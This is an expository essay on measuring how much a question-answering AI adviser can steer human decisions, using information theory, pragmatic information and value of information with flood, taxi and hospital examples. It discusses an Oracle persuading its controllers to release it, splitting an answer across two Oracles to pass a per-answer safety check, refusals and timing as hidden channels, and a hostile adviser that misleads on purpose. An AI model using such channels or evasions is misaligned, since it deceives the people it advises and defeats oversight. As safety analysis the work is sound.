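# Measuring how much an advice-giving AI can steer outcomes

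## What has to be measured

An AI adviser only answers questions. Its answer may be a single word or a long essay, and a person reads it and decides what to do. Examples include a chatbot with no access to other software and a program that suggests a diagnosis to a doctor or a portfolio to a saver. People who work on AI safety (the study of how to keep powerful AI systems from doing harm) have long discussed such advisers because a system that can only answer looks easier to control than one that can act. How much easier depends on how much its answers affect outcomes.

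### The claim that an adviser is limited

Karnofsky, who was then helping to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, stated the claim clearly in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* in 2012. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes it can ask for another. Karnofsky called this a "tool" and contrasted it with an "agent". Both work out which action would do best on some measure, but a tool displays the result for the user to consider, while an agent carries the action out. He thought a very capable AI would be far safer as a tool than as an agent, because a tool has no goal that a misleading display could serve. He allowed that a tool might still misread a question and rank the wrong option first.

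Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, were less comfortable. Their "Oracle" is an AI confined to a box and able only to answer questions. They point out that even if the box is perfect, "the AI can affect the world through its answers". They worry about an Oracle that maximises a reward and would get more of it by persuading its controllers to release it. Karnofsky's tool has no such reward, so the two accounts differ on whether the answers serve an aim. Neither gives any reason to think that the answers have no effect, and drivers follow a map's directions whether or not the map has an aim.

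*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, makes a more technical version of the claim. It proposes a "Scientist AI" that only estimates how probable an answer to a given question is. This limits the system's affordances, the actions it can take in the world. Each question has exactly one correct probability, so an ideal version of the system would have no freedom to choose an answer for its effect. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a real neural network would only approximate this ideal. They also describe how a user could undo the restriction by repeatedly asking the system what an agent would do to reach some goal and carrying out each reply. The system would still only answer questions, but the user and the system together would behave like an agent.

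An adviser, then, is limited largely by the people its advice has to go through. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) calls an environment "mediated" when an AI's output has real effects only after a human interprets it, decides on it or acts on it. The paper grades a system's efficacy from 0 to 5 by how much control it has over outcomes and how consequential its environment is. A system with comprehensive impact in a mediated environment scores 4, the same as a system with intermediate impact that handles physical objects directly. The scale is meant as a rough guide to be refined, and it has no units.

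One numerical candidate is empowerment, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far a system's actions can change what it later perceives. It suits robots better than advisers, because a system that answers one question and never observes the result would score about zero, even if its answer had started a war.

### From answer to outcome

An AI's answer reaches a reader, the reader makes a decision, and the decision affects an outcome. The answer's effect can shrink or grow at each step, so each step has to be measured separately.

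A *bit* is the information in one choice between two equally likely options, such as "yes" and "no". *Bandwidth* is the number of bits an answer can carry, which is at most log2 of the number of possible answers. An AI that has to pick one item from a list of 1,024 has a bandwidth of at most 10 bits, because 2 to the power of 10 is 1,024. Bandwidth depends only on what the system could have sent, so it stays the same if nobody reads the answer.

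*Reach* is the number of people who receive answers from the same system. ChatGPT had a weekly reach of 900 million users by February 2026, according to *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). A private model that only one pharmacist consults has a reach of one.

An answer can change a reader's thinking before there is any decision to observe. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), participants worked through cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and after each one reported which of eight kinds of influence the AI had had on them. Those who saw a recommended treatment were more likely than those who saw other kinds of AI advice to report that it gave them an initial plan, and more likely to report that it made them second-guess their plan (p = 0.019 for each, where p is the probability of a difference at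 least this large if the type of advice had no effect). A smaller difference, in how often the AI prompted people to go back and reassess the patient, could well be chance (p = 0.16). These results rely on self-reports, and people may not know what influenced them.

*Uptake* is how far people act on the advice they receive. If a saver planned to hold 40% of her pension in shares, an AI recommends 60%, and she settles on 50%, she has moved halfway to the recommendation. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), an experiment on pension portfolios, nearly one fifth of participants did not revise their choice. The rest moved only part of the way, and also made changes unrelated to the advice. A measurement that records only "followed" or "ignored" would miss most of this.

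Surveys of trust are a poor substitute for observing decisions. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites a finding that radiologists rated the same advice less favourably when it was labelled as AI, but the label changed neither their accuracy nor how much they relied on the advice. Someone looking only at the ratings would have wrongly concluded that the label reduced the advice's influence.

The last link runs from decision to outcome. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, separated a weather forecast's quality, or how well it matches the actual weather, from its value, or the benefit decision makers get from using it. A perfect forecast of a storm over an ocean with no ships has high quality but no value. For an adviser, the counterpart of value is *leverage*, the change in expected outcome per bit of answer. The expected outcome is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by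 their probabilities. If a one-bit reply about tonight's frost saves a fruit grower 2,000 on average, its leverage is 2,000 per bit.

*Accumulation* is the build-up of influence over many answers to the same user or institution. A minister who reads a briefing from the same system every morning may, after a year, hold a view of the economy that no single briefing could have given her. Armstrong and O'Rourke give a starker example. Suppose that experts judge any message of up to 5 bits to be safe, and that a question has 1,024 possible answers, so a full answer takes 10 bits. If a user gets the first 5 bits from one Oracle and the remaining 5 from another, a check that looks at one answer at a time will pass both halves, even though the 10-bit whole may not be safe.

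*Influence* is any difference an answer makes to what happens, intended or not. For example, a chatbot has influence if it gives a traveller the wrong departure time and the traveller misses a wedding as a result. *Steering* is influence in which a person or a training process selects the answers to make a particular outcome more likely. A travel assistant is steering if it lists only the trains of the company that pays its developer. The size of an effect doesn't show whether it is steering, because that depends on how the answers were produced.

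The wording of an answer doesn't reliably show its effect on decisions either. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, talking to the AI pulled people's decisions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, even though the AI gave users 63% more arguments for the option they already favoured than against it. An auditor who had only the transcripts would have wrongly concluded that the AI pushed people further towards where they already leaned.

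### Why one number will not do

Advice that carries very little information can still have a large effect on outcomes. Suppose a student asks an AI for a 5,000-word essay on naval history and never opens it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, each word can carry up to about 15.6 bits, so the essay can carry at most about 78,000 bits. (The real figure is much lower, because most strings of words are nonsense.) A naval commander asks another AI whether the aircraft approaching his ship is hostile and gets a yes or no, which carries at most one bit. That answer may decide whether a few hundred people live, while the unread essay changes nothing, even though its upper limit is tens of thousands of times higher.

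Leverage puts those two in the right order, but it can't distinguish the next two. In the first, an AI tells one person that a certain painkiller is safe to take with alcohol. In the second, the same AI gives the same sentence to everyone who asks. The bits and the leverage per reader are the same in both cases, and only the reach differs. ChatGPT has 900 million weekly users. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one in a thousand of them asks this question in a given week, and that the answer changes what one in a hundred of those people does. Then 9,000 people behave differently because of one sentence, though no single reader's case would look remarkable.

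Multiplying bits, leverage and the number of readers gives a reasonable first guess at how much an AI's advice can steer outcomes. The guess goes wrong when the advice changes what else the reader does before deciding. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) presents a mathematical model of a person who hears advice and then chooses how much effort to spend on finding out more. In the model, informative advice can still make the final decision worse.

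In an invented example of this mechanism, a doctor must choose between two treatments and has no idea which is right. The right choice is worth 100 and the wrong one 0. A scan would identify the right one, but the time and trouble it takes would subtract 20. Without an adviser she orders the scan, because 100 − 20 = 80 is better than the 50 she can expect from guessing. Now an AI that is right 85% of the time recommends one of the treatments. Following it without a scan is worth 85 on average, so she skips the scan. She is better off by 5 on average, but the patient's chance of getting the right treatment has fallen from 100% to 85%.

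The doctor in this example makes no mistake, which is a problem for scoring an adviser on accuracy alone. The model implies that an evaluation should track what people look up after the advice as well as what they finally choose. This result is theoretical, and experiments would have to show how often real users fall into the harmful region.

### The flood office

A small example with fixed numbers makes it possible to compare the measurements. A flood office has to decide whether to evacuate a riverside town, and it asks an AI. Before the AI answers, the office believes the chance of a flood is 10%. Evacuating costs 5 million, whether or not the town floods. Staying costs 100 million if the town floods and nothing if it doesn't.

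| | Flood (10%) | No flood (90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Evacuate | 5 million | 5 million |
| Stay | 100 million | 0 |

The smallest useful answer is one word, "evacuate" or "stay". The set-up doesn't specify how well the AI can predict the flood, how much the office trusts it, or whether anything in the AI's training or instructions favours one of the two words. Depending on these details, the same answer can be very useful or very harmful.

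The measurements follow in this order, each using results from the ones before:

1. Count the bits that an answer can carry, and count separately the bits that change what the reader does.
2. Work out what one answer is worth, by comparing the expected outcome with it and without it.
3. Set that figure beside brief messages from the past whose consequences historians have traced.
4. Look for a ceiling on what an answer can do when it has to come from a short list.
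5. Use control theory, the mathematics of keeping a system in a desired state, to find how far a given number of bits can narrow the range of outcomes.
6. Test whether the answers favour a particular outcome, which separates steering from mere influence.
7. Measure uptake by comparing people's decisions before and after they see the advice.
8. Add up the effects of many answers on one user or institution.
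9. Add up small effects across everyone within the system's reach.
10. Combine the figures for a whole system, and mark which of them are proven ceilings and which are estimates.

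## Counting the bits in an answer, and the bits that change a decision

### The raw count

The flood office's AI can reply "evacuate" or "stay", so its answer carries at most one bit. In Claude Shannon's information theory, an answer chosen from N possibilities carries at most log2 N bits. *Recent Contributions to The Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Weaver, 1949) explains that Shannon used a logarithm because it lets bits add up naturally. For example, three on-off switches have 8 possible settings, and log2 8 is 3, or one bit per switch.

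The length of a message doesn't affect how many bits it carries. Weaver imagined a sender with only two messages, the King James Bible and the word "Yes". If both sides agree beforehand that "off" stands for the Bible and "on" for "Yes", a single switch can send either. Likewise, an AI that can only reply with one of two prewritten ten-page reports has a bandwidth of one bit.

When some answers are more likely than others, the average answer carries less than log2 N bits. Shannon's *entropy* gives the amount:

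H = −Σ pᵢ log2 pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of answer i, and the sum runs over all the answers. Suppose the flood office's AI predicts floods perfectly, and so replies "evacuate" 10% of the time. Each "evacuate" carries −log2 0.1 = 3.32 bits, and each "stay" carries 0.15. The average is 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.47 bits. A single answer can carry more than one bit, but the average over two possible answers never does. A choice from 1,024 options carries an average of 10 bits only if all of them are equally likely. If the AI recommends one option half the time and spreads the other half evenly over the remaining 1,023, the entropy drops to about 6 bits.

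Entropy describes ordinary use well, but it depends on probabilities that outsiders seldom know and that further training can change, so log2 N is the safer upper bound.

Noise reduces how much information gets through. *The Mathematics of Communication* (Weaver, 1949) describes the *capacity* of a noisy channel as the highest rate at which useful information can cross it, after subtracting the uncertainty that the noise adds. Suppose an AI's yes or no reaches a ship by radio, and one word in ten arrives as its opposite. The capacity is then 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits per word. Repeating the word makes a mistake less likely but takes longer. Text on a screen has almost no noise, so its capacity is close to log2 N.

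The bits in a page of English are harder to count, because nobody can list all the possible pages. Take 500 words, or about 3,000 characters with spaces. If all 26 letters and the space were equally likely, each character would carry log2 27 = 4.75 bits and the page about 14,000. Real English is much more predictable. Weaver noted that after "in the event", the next word is quite likely to be "that" and very unlikely to be "elephant". He put the redundancy of English at about 50%, which would leave about 7,000 bits. Later estimates give fewer bits. *LLMZip* (2023), a paper on compressing text with language models, cites an estimate by Cover and King of at most 1.3 bits per character, or 3,900 bits for the page. *Entropy Rate Estimation for Markov Chains with Large State Space* (2018) put the best language models of its time at about 4.55 bits per word, or roughly 2,300 bits for the page.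 At that rate, the unopened essay on naval history, whose ceiling was 78,000 bits, holds about 23,000.

Newer work suggests there is no single right figure. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, gave real text to four language models and recorded the probability each model assigned to the next chunk. Less probable chunks take more bits to encode, and the average number of bits can't be lower than the true entropy, so it gives an upper bound. With 100 characters of context, the results were within the limits Shannon had found by having people guess the next letter. They kept decreasing as the context grew to about 10,000 characters, because text becomes more predictable the more of it one has seen. A page at the end of a long report therefore carries fewer bits than the same page read on its own.

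AI-written pages may carry even fewer bits. Scharringhausen (2026), in *Entropy in Large Language Models*, had 18 models write essays on subjects such as countries, mammals and European apples, and found lower entropy per word than in a collection of American English (about 0.6 bits, against 0.72 for the collection's written text). He warns that his samples are probably too small. His figures are also several times lower than the other estimates, so only the direction of the difference is useful.

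These are all averages for normal writing, and a system that chose its words for a hidden purpose could encode more. An auditor who needs a ceiling for the page should use the 14,000-bit figure, and raise it if the system can also use capitals, digits and punctuation.

### What a count of the words misses

Weaver wrote that information concerns "not so much what you do say, as ... what you could say". A count of the bits in an answer should include anything the system can vary and a reader can notice, not only words.

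A system that can reply "yes", "no" or "I can't help with that" has three possible answers, so each reply can carry at most log2 3 = 1.58 bits. If it refuses only when the true answer would embarrass its developer, the user can infer the answer from the refusal. The option to refuse adds the most bits when there are few other possible answers. Adding it to a list of 1,024 answers raises the maximum by about a thousandth of a bit.

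Timing can add bits to an answer. If a system can delay its yes or no by any whole number of seconds from 1 to 60, and the user can see the clock, there are 2 × 60 = 120 distinguishable answers, or 6.9 bits. Adding a confidence score in whole per cent, from 0 to 100, to a yes or no gives 202 possible answers, or 7.7 bits. These figures are worst cases, since a user who ignores the delay learns nothing from it, but a program that reads the system's answers might respond to it.

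To limit the bandwidth to one bit, an engineer has to remove these extras. The system can release every answer at a fixed time, in a fixed format, and with a default word in place of a refusal. But if the default is "stay", the flood office can no longer tell a considered "stay" from a failure, which could be more dangerous than the extra half a bit.

### Symbols, meaning and conduct

Even a full count of the bits in an answer doesn't show how it affects a reader. Weaver separated three problems in communication. Level A is the technical problem of how accurately the symbols arrive. Level B is how well the receiver's understanding matches what the sender meant. Level C is whether the message leads the receiver to act as the sender wished.

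A pharmacist's instruction can fail at any of the three levels. If a smudge turns "1.0 mg" into "10 mg", the failure is at level A. If the label reads "biweekly" and the patient takes the tablet twice a week rather than every two weeks, the failure is at level B. If the patient understands the label but leaves the bottle in a drawer, the failure is at level C.

Shannon's measure belongs to level A, and he left meaning out on purpose. A telephone line has to carry whatever callers say, so its design depends on the range of possible messages, not on what they mean. Weaver compared the theory to a clerk who accepts every telegram, whether the news is sad or joyful. By Shannon's measure, random letters carry more bits per character than sound medical advice, because they are harder to predict.

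Weaver thought a general theory would also need to include the capacity of the audience. He suggested, only as an analogy, that giving people more than they can absorb probably causes general confusion, rather than just wasting the excess. If this holds for advice, a longer answer could have less effect on what people do than a short one.

The philosophers Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap took up level B in 1953. Weinberger's *A Theory of Pragmatic Information and Its Application to the Quasi-species Model* summarises their requirement that a message should have more semantic information the more conclusions follow from it. "The bridge closes on Tuesday" has more than "the bridge closes on Tuesday or Wednesday", because everything that follows from the vaguer sentence also follows from the exact one. Taken literally, the requirement gives the top score to a message that contradicts itself,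 since in standard logic every statement follows from a contradiction. It also gives the sentence about the bridge the same score for a commuter as for someone on another continent. A measure of an adviser's effect on decisions therefore has to include the person who decides.

### Scrambling an answer to see which parts matter

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, proposed a way to separate the bits that matter from the bits that don't. They study physical systems, and they say a bit matters if the system needs it to go on existing. For example, a bird that hides food has a memory that matches the places where the food is. To test whether the match matters, they scramble it and compare how the system fares with and without it.

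Swapping rocks between fields hardly changes how many of them crumble within a year. Hurricanes that start over a different patch of warm ocean are in much the same state an hour later. Birds that wake up in a random part of the forest can't find their food stores, and more of them die. The birds depend on information about their surroundings, while the rocks and hurricanes hardly do.

Scrambling the whole match between a system and its surroundings shows only that some of the information mattered. To find out which, Kolchinsky and Wolpert scramble only part of the match, by treating some states of the surroundings as if they were the same. They look for the partial scrambling that destroys the most information without making the system any worse at surviving. The information that remains is the system's *semantic information*. For example, if an animal has one bit of information about which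 of two places holds food, and 1,000 other bits that make no difference to its survival, only the bit about food is semantic.

In a small simulation, food lies in one of five places in a row, and an agent in the middle knows which. That knowledge is log2 5 = 2.32 bits. The agent can eat at once if the food is in its own place or the one on either side, so it only needs to know whether the food is far left, close by or far right. These have probabilities of 20%, 60% and 20%, which gives an entropy of 1.37 bits. So about 60% of what the agent knows affects its survival.

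The same idea works for advice if the reader's decision takes the place of survival:

1. Choose the decision, and record how often readers make each choice after seeing the original answer.
2. Replace one part of the answer with something else the system could plausibly have written there, and give the new version to a similar group of readers.
3. Compare the choices of the two groups.
4. Repeat with other parts and with combinations of parts, until only the distinctions that change the decision are left.

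Suppose an AI recommends one of eight equally likely doses of a drug, from 10 to 80 milligrams, and adds a page of pharmacology. A hospital buyer has to decide whether to order small vials, which hold up to 40 milligrams, or large ones. Changing the dose from 40 to 50 would change the order, but changing it from 20 to 30 or rewriting the page would not. The dose carries 3 bits, the page carries perhaps 3,900, and one bit decides the order. The nurse who gives the injection uses all 3 bits of the dose, so the same answer can have different numbers of relevant bits for different decisions. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's results similarly depend on what the analyst treats as the system and how long the analyst follows it.

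Replacing a part works better than deleting it, because a gap can itself affect the reader. Someone who notices an obvious gap in a list of side effects may become suspicious. Testing combinations of parts matters because an AI often repeats its advice. If it recommends surgery in its first and last paragraphs, altering only one may change nothing, and a careless tester would conclude that neither matters. Kolchinsky and Wolpert describe the same situation for an animal that knows of two equally good sources of food and has time to reach only one.

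Unlike the sepsis study, the test doesn't rely on people's own accounts of what influenced them. However, it needs many more readers to detect small effects. With the usual statistical standards (a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), about 20 readers per group are enough to detect a change from 50% to 90% choosing an option, but a change from 50% to 52% takes almost 10,000 per group. The altered advice may also be wrong, so tests involving drugs or floods should use invented cases.

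### Pragmatic information

A tester who knows which parts of an answer matter still needs a figure for how much they change the decision. Weinberger, a researcher in finance and biology, calls this figure *pragmatic information*. He compares the probabilities of the receiver's actions before and after a message, using a quantity that statisticians call relative entropy:

D = Σ pᵢ log2 (pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here qᵢ is the probability of action i before the message and pᵢ is its probability afterwards. If the message doesn't change these probabilities, every ratio is 1, so every logarithm is 0 and D is 0.

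Suppose a hospital manager is as likely as not to buy a new scanner. She reads a ten-page memo from an AI, and the probability that she buys rises to 90%. A manager at another hospital starts out equally undecided, gets the one-word answer "buy", and also ends up at 90%. For each of them:

D = 0.9 × log2 (0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × log2 (0.1 / 0.5) = 0.76 − 0.23 = 0.53 bits

At 1.3 bits per character, the memo holds about 39,000 bits, and the single word holds at most one. But the two messages carry the same pragmatic information. Weinberger says the measure should give messages the same score if they lead to the same decision probabilities, whatever their length or content.

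A few other shifts show how the scale behaves.

| Probability of buying, before → after | Pragmatic information (bits) |
|---|---|
| 50% → 50% | 0 |
| 90% → 99% | 0.10 |
| 50% → 90% | 0.53 |
| 90% → 50% | 0.74 |
| 50% → 100% | 1.00 |
| 1% → 50% | 2.33 |

Making an unlikely action likely scores much higher than making a likely one almost certain. The measure also isn't symmetrical. Moving the manager from 90% back to 50% takes more bits than moving her from 50% to 90%. Weinberger puts the new probabilities first in the comparison because he assumes, "perhaps naively", that they improve on the old ones.

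Weinberger's later paper, *Towards a Theory of Pragmatic Information* (2024), applies the formula to the receiver's beliefs about the world instead of directly to the actions. In his example, a slot machine with unknown odds, every result carries the same number of Shannon bits on average, but each new result is less useful for deciding whether to keep playing. By his formula, a win on the first play provides 0.08 bits of pragmatic information, while another win after ten plays with five wins provides only 0.004. Measuring beliefs works for a gambler whose reasoning is known. For an adviser with human readers, the older version, which measures actions, is more practical because a researcher can count how many people buy the scanner but can't look up how strongly they believe in it.

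An answer's pragmatic information can be larger than its bandwidth. Suppose a harbour master closes the port on one day in ten. An AI starts to advise her, replies "close" on half of all days and "open" on the rest, and she always obeys. A day with "close" scores log2 (1 / 0.1) = 3.32 bits and a day with "open" scores log2 (1 / 0.9) = 0.15, so the average is 1.74 bits a day, although each answer can carry only one. By Weinberger's theorem, one bit of that total comes from her choice now following the answer, and the other 0.74 from her closing the port on 50% of days instead of 10%.

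If the AI replied "close" every day, its answers would have zero entropy because they would be entirely predictable. The person it advises would still go from closing on a tenth of days to closing on all of them, a shift of 3.32 bits. An auditor who measured only how varied the answers were would miss this shift.

Weinberger's earlier paper stated that the entropy of the messages always limits their pragmatic information. The later paper corrects this, since the limit holds only if the receiver's average behaviour is the same with the advice as without it. Pragmatic information can never exceed −log2 of the probability of the action that was least likely before the advice, which is 3.32 bits for the harbour master. Weaver argued that any limit at the level of symbols must also apply to meaning and conduct. He was right about the variety of responses, since two possible answers can produce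 at most two patterns of behaviour in the same reader. But the number of answers doesn't limit how far each pattern is from what the reader would have done alone.

The measure ignores stakes, so a 0.53-bit shift in the choice of a sandwich counts as much as the same shift in the decision to evacuate a town. It also doesn't distinguish good advice from bad. Weinberger points out that disinformation scores the same as useful information if it moves the probabilities equally far.

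The score also depends on both the message and its receiver. If the second manager had already been 90% sure of buying, the word "buy" might not have changed her probability of buying, and its pragmatic information would have been zero. In Weinberger's example, the day's total on a cash register is informative to a shopkeeper if he trusts the machine and worthless if he thinks its software is faulty. A reader who can't take the message in also gets nothing from it, and Weinberger adds that market data has sometimes overwhelmed him in this way. Any figure for an AI system's pragmatic information therefore needs a description of its readers.

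The same group figures can result from different numbers of changed decisions. Suppose that 50 out of 100 managers would have bought the scanner without advice, and 90 buy it with advice. The advice may have changed 40 decisions, all towards buying, or it may have changed 50, with 45 doubters deciding to buy and 5 buyers deciding not to. The formula gives 0.53 bits in both cases.

The formula's most awkward gap is that it can't handle options the reader had never thought of, because it divides by the earlier probability, which would be zero. Weinberger's earlier paper assumes that messages change the likelihood of existing possibilities and don't open up new ones, but new suggestions are one of the main things people want from an adviser. A researcher can give the unknown option a small starting probability, but the result then depends heavily on that guess. If an AI tells a patient about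 a treatment she had never heard of and she becomes 50% likely to choose it, the shift is 2.33 bits from a starting probability of 1% and 3.98 bits from 0.1%.

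## Working out what one answer is worth

Bits and probabilities don't measure the stakes of a decision. To include the stakes, an analyst has to compare the decision's expected outcome with and without the answer.

### The value of information

The difference between the two is the *value of information*. According to *The Value of Information in War*, the Stanford professor Ronald Howard founded the theory in 1966. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer had already described the value of a statistical sample in a similar way in 1961. In one of Howard's examples, which an explainer on cur.at works through, a firm bids for a contract without knowing the lowest rival bid. Howard asked how much the firm should pay a clairvoyant to reveal it. In the explainer's version, the firm can expect a profit of about 422 if it bids as well as it can without that information. The most it should pay the clairvoyant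 is the extra profit it could expect from knowing the rival bid.

The formula is:

V = Σ P(s) × maxₐ E(u | a, s) − maxₐ E(u | a)

Here s is an answer, P(s) is the probability of receiving it, a is an action and u is the outcome. Each "max" picks the action with the best expected outcome. The sum is the average result of choosing the best action after each possible answer, and the last term is the result of choosing the best action without an answer.

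Without advice, the flood office evacuates for 5 million, because staying carries a 10% chance of losing 100 million, an expected loss of 10 million. An AI that always predicts correctly lets it evacuate only when a flood is coming, which costs 10% × 5 = 0.5 million on average. The advice is worth 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 million.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) explains that the value of information is never negative because a person who makes the best use of an answer can always ignore it. The paper adds that no one can gain more than V from the answer, however they use it.

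The same answer can be worth more to one reader than to another. In 1951 the statistician David Blackwell found a way to rank some sources of information without knowing who will use them. One source ranks above another if its owner could imitate the other by adding random errors. Everyone then does at least as well with the higher-ranked source, whatever they want or believed beforehand. Behringer and Belavkin (2023), in *The Value of Information and Circular Settings*, point out that this ranking doesn't show how the value of information changes with a person's preferences. Many pairs of sources also can't be ranked this way.

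Suppose a jumpy AI warns of every flood but also raises a false alarm 20% of the times no flood is coming. A reticent AI never raises a false alarm but misses half the floods. The flood office could buy either one, and so could a larger town that faces the same 10% risk and 100 million in damage but would pay 60 million to evacuate.

| Value of the advice | Flood office | Larger town |
|---|---|---|
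| Jumpy AI | 3.6 million | 0 |
| Reticent AI | 0 | 2 million |

The reticent AI doesn't help the flood office because the chance of a flood is still 5.3% when the AI gives no warning. Staying would then cost 5.3 million on average, so the office evacuates either way. The jumpy AI doesn't help the larger town because the chance of a flood after a warning is only 36%, and evacuating makes sense for that town only above 60%. A test of accuracy alone couldn't show which of the two systems has more effect on decisions.

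### The steering range

The value of information assumes that the reader interprets every answer correctly. Suppose instead that the AI knows whether a flood is coming but always recommends the wrong action, and that the office believes it. Staying when a flood is coming adds 10% × 100 = 10 million to the average cost, and evacuating when no flood is coming adds 90% × 5 = 4.5 million. The total is 14.5 million, or 9.5 million more than with no advice.

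The *steering range* is the gap between the best and worst answers an adviser could give to a person who follows them. Here, a one-bit answer has a steering range of 14.5 − 0.5 = 14 million, more than three times the value of information.

The hostile AI's answers contain as much information about the flood as the honest AI's. If the office knew that every answer was wrong, it could do the opposite each time and pay only 0.5 million. The formula for V assumes that the reader knows how the answers relate to the facts, so it gives the hostile AI the same value as the honest one, 4.5 million. This assumption is the main reason the standard value understates how much an adviser can do.

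For an adviser who knows the facts and a reader who always obeys, the steering range is:

R = Σ P(ω) × [best outcome in ω − worst outcome in ω]

Here ω is a possible state of the world, and the best and worst outcomes are those of the available actions. For the flood office, R = 0.1 × 95 + 0.9 × 5 = 14 million.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) use a similar comparison in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*. They calculate what a rational person would earn after receiving a false signal, and note that it can't exceed what the true signal would have earned. In their weather example, a person loses 100 by going out in the rain without an umbrella and 50 by carrying one on a dry day. If it rains on 30% of days, someone who believes a forecast that is always wrong loses an average of 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 50 = 65 a day. They use false signals to explain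 AI predictions, not to study deception, but the arithmetic is the same.

The steering range and the value of information can move in opposite directions. The table shows what happens if the office starts with a different estimate of the chance of a flood and the estimate is correct. All costs are in millions.

| Chance of flood | Cost without advice | Cost with honest AI | Cost with hostile AI | Value of information | Steering range |
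|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.05 | 5.95 | 0.95 | 5.9 |
| 5% | 5 | 0.25 | 9.75 | 4.75 | 9.5 |
| 10% | 5 | 0.5 | 14.5 | 4.5 | 14 |
| 50% | 5 | 2.5 | 52.5 | 2.5 | 50 |
| 90% | 5 | 4.5 | 90.5 | 0.5 | 86 |

The value of information peaks at a 5% chance of flooding, where evacuating and staying have the same expected cost. The steering range keeps rising beyond that, because the likelier a flood is, the more often an AI can persuade the office to stay for one. At 90%, honest advice is worth only half a million, but a hostile AI could cost the office 86 million. In practice, an office almost sure of a flood would probably question advice to stay.

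That doubt matters as much as the stakes. Suppose the office follows the AI with probability f and otherwise evacuates as it would have done alone. The steering range is then 14 × f million, so it falls to 7 million if the office follows half the time and to zero if it never does. Experiments can estimate f for real readers. If the stakes were 1,000 times larger, so that evacuating cost 5 billion and an unexpected flood cost 100 billion, the steering range at f = 1 would rise to 14 billion, but the answer would still be one bit. Leverage therefore depends on the stakes and on how readily the reader acts, and shortening the answers changes neither.

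The adviser's own knowledge also matters, but less than one might expect. An obedient office loses an average of 10 million if an AI that knows nothing about the river always replies "stay", and 5 million if it always replies "evacuate". That 5 million difference is over a third of the full range, even though the answers have zero entropy in both cases.

### What a given number of bits can buy

The flood office has only two options, so one bit is enough. When there are more options, an analyst may want to know how much each extra bit could improve the outcome. The Soviet physicist Ruslan Stratonovich and his colleagues developed a theory of this in the 1960s. For each number of bits, they calculated the highest expected utility (a numerical score for how good an outcome is) that an ideal adviser could achieve. Plotted on a graph, these values form a curve that starts at the best result without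 advice and rises with the number of bits.

The curve depends on what counts as a bit. Belavkin (2014), in *Asymmetry of Risk and Value of Information*, describes the three limits that Stratonovich used:

- The Hartley limit restricts the number of possible answers. With N answers, the count is log2 N bits, which is the same as bandwidth.
- The Boltzmann limit restricts the entropy of the answers, so answers that the adviser rarely gives add little to the count.
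- The Shannon limit restricts *mutual information*, the average amount by which an answer reduces the uncertainty about the facts.

The jumpy AI shows how much the counts can differ. It has two possible answers, which is 1 bit. It warns 28% of the time, so its answers have an entropy of 0.86 bits. Because most of its warnings are false, its answers provide only 0.21 bits of mutual information about the flood, but they save the office 3.6 million. A perfect AI provides 0.47 bits and saves 4.5 million, so the jumpy AI delivers 80% of the value with 44% of the information.

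Stratonovich's Hartley and Boltzmann limits allow only advisers whose answer depends on the facts alone. The Shannon limit also allows random errors, as with the jumpy AI. Mutual information never exceeds entropy, and entropy never exceeds log2 N, so the Shannon curve is never below the Boltzmann curve, which is never below the Hartley curve. An auditor who knows only the number of possible answers can therefore use the Shannon curve as an upper limit on the benefit. This is useful because the Hartley curve is much harder to calculate, as it requires a search through the possible ways of grouping the facts. *Value of Information in the Mean-Square Case* (Belavkin, Pardalos and Principe, 2024) compares the task to training a neural network. Stratonovich showed that the difference between the curves becomes negligible in large problems.

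Stratonovich's example had eight equally spaced points on a circle. Behringer and Belavkin turn it into a story about a taxi driver. A passenger will appear at one of the points, each equally likely, and the driver wants to wait as close to the passenger as possible. Neighbouring points are 1 apart, and she can drive either way round, so she is never more than 4 away.

With no information, every waiting place is equally good and the average distance is (0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1) / 8 = 2. With one bit, she can learn which half of the circle the passenger will be in. If she waits at one of the two middle points of that half, the possible distances are 1, 0, 1 and 2, which average 1. A second bit narrows the choice to two neighbouring points and reduces the average to 0.5. With 3 bits she knows the exact point, and the distance is 0.

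The table adds the average distance if a hostile adviser with the same number of bits sends her to the worst place.

| Bits | Average distance, best advice | Average distance, worst advice | Steering range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

These figures use the Hartley limit. Under the Shannon limit, Behringer and Belavkin's formulas give an average distance of about 0.64 instead of 1 for one bit. An AI could achieve this by naming one of the eight points, if it were right 53% of the time and usually off by only one point otherwise. Each answer would then have three bits of bandwidth but provide only one bit of information about where the passenger will be.

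The curve assumes that the adviser picks the most useful bits. Suppose the driver numbers the points from 0 to 7 and learns only whether the passenger's point is odd or even. If it is even and she waits at point 0, the possible distances are 0, 2, 4 and 2, so the average is still 2. No other waiting point gives a lower average, so the bit is worth nothing. But if she already knows that the passenger will be at point 0 or point 1, she learns which one from the same bit, and it is worth 0.5.

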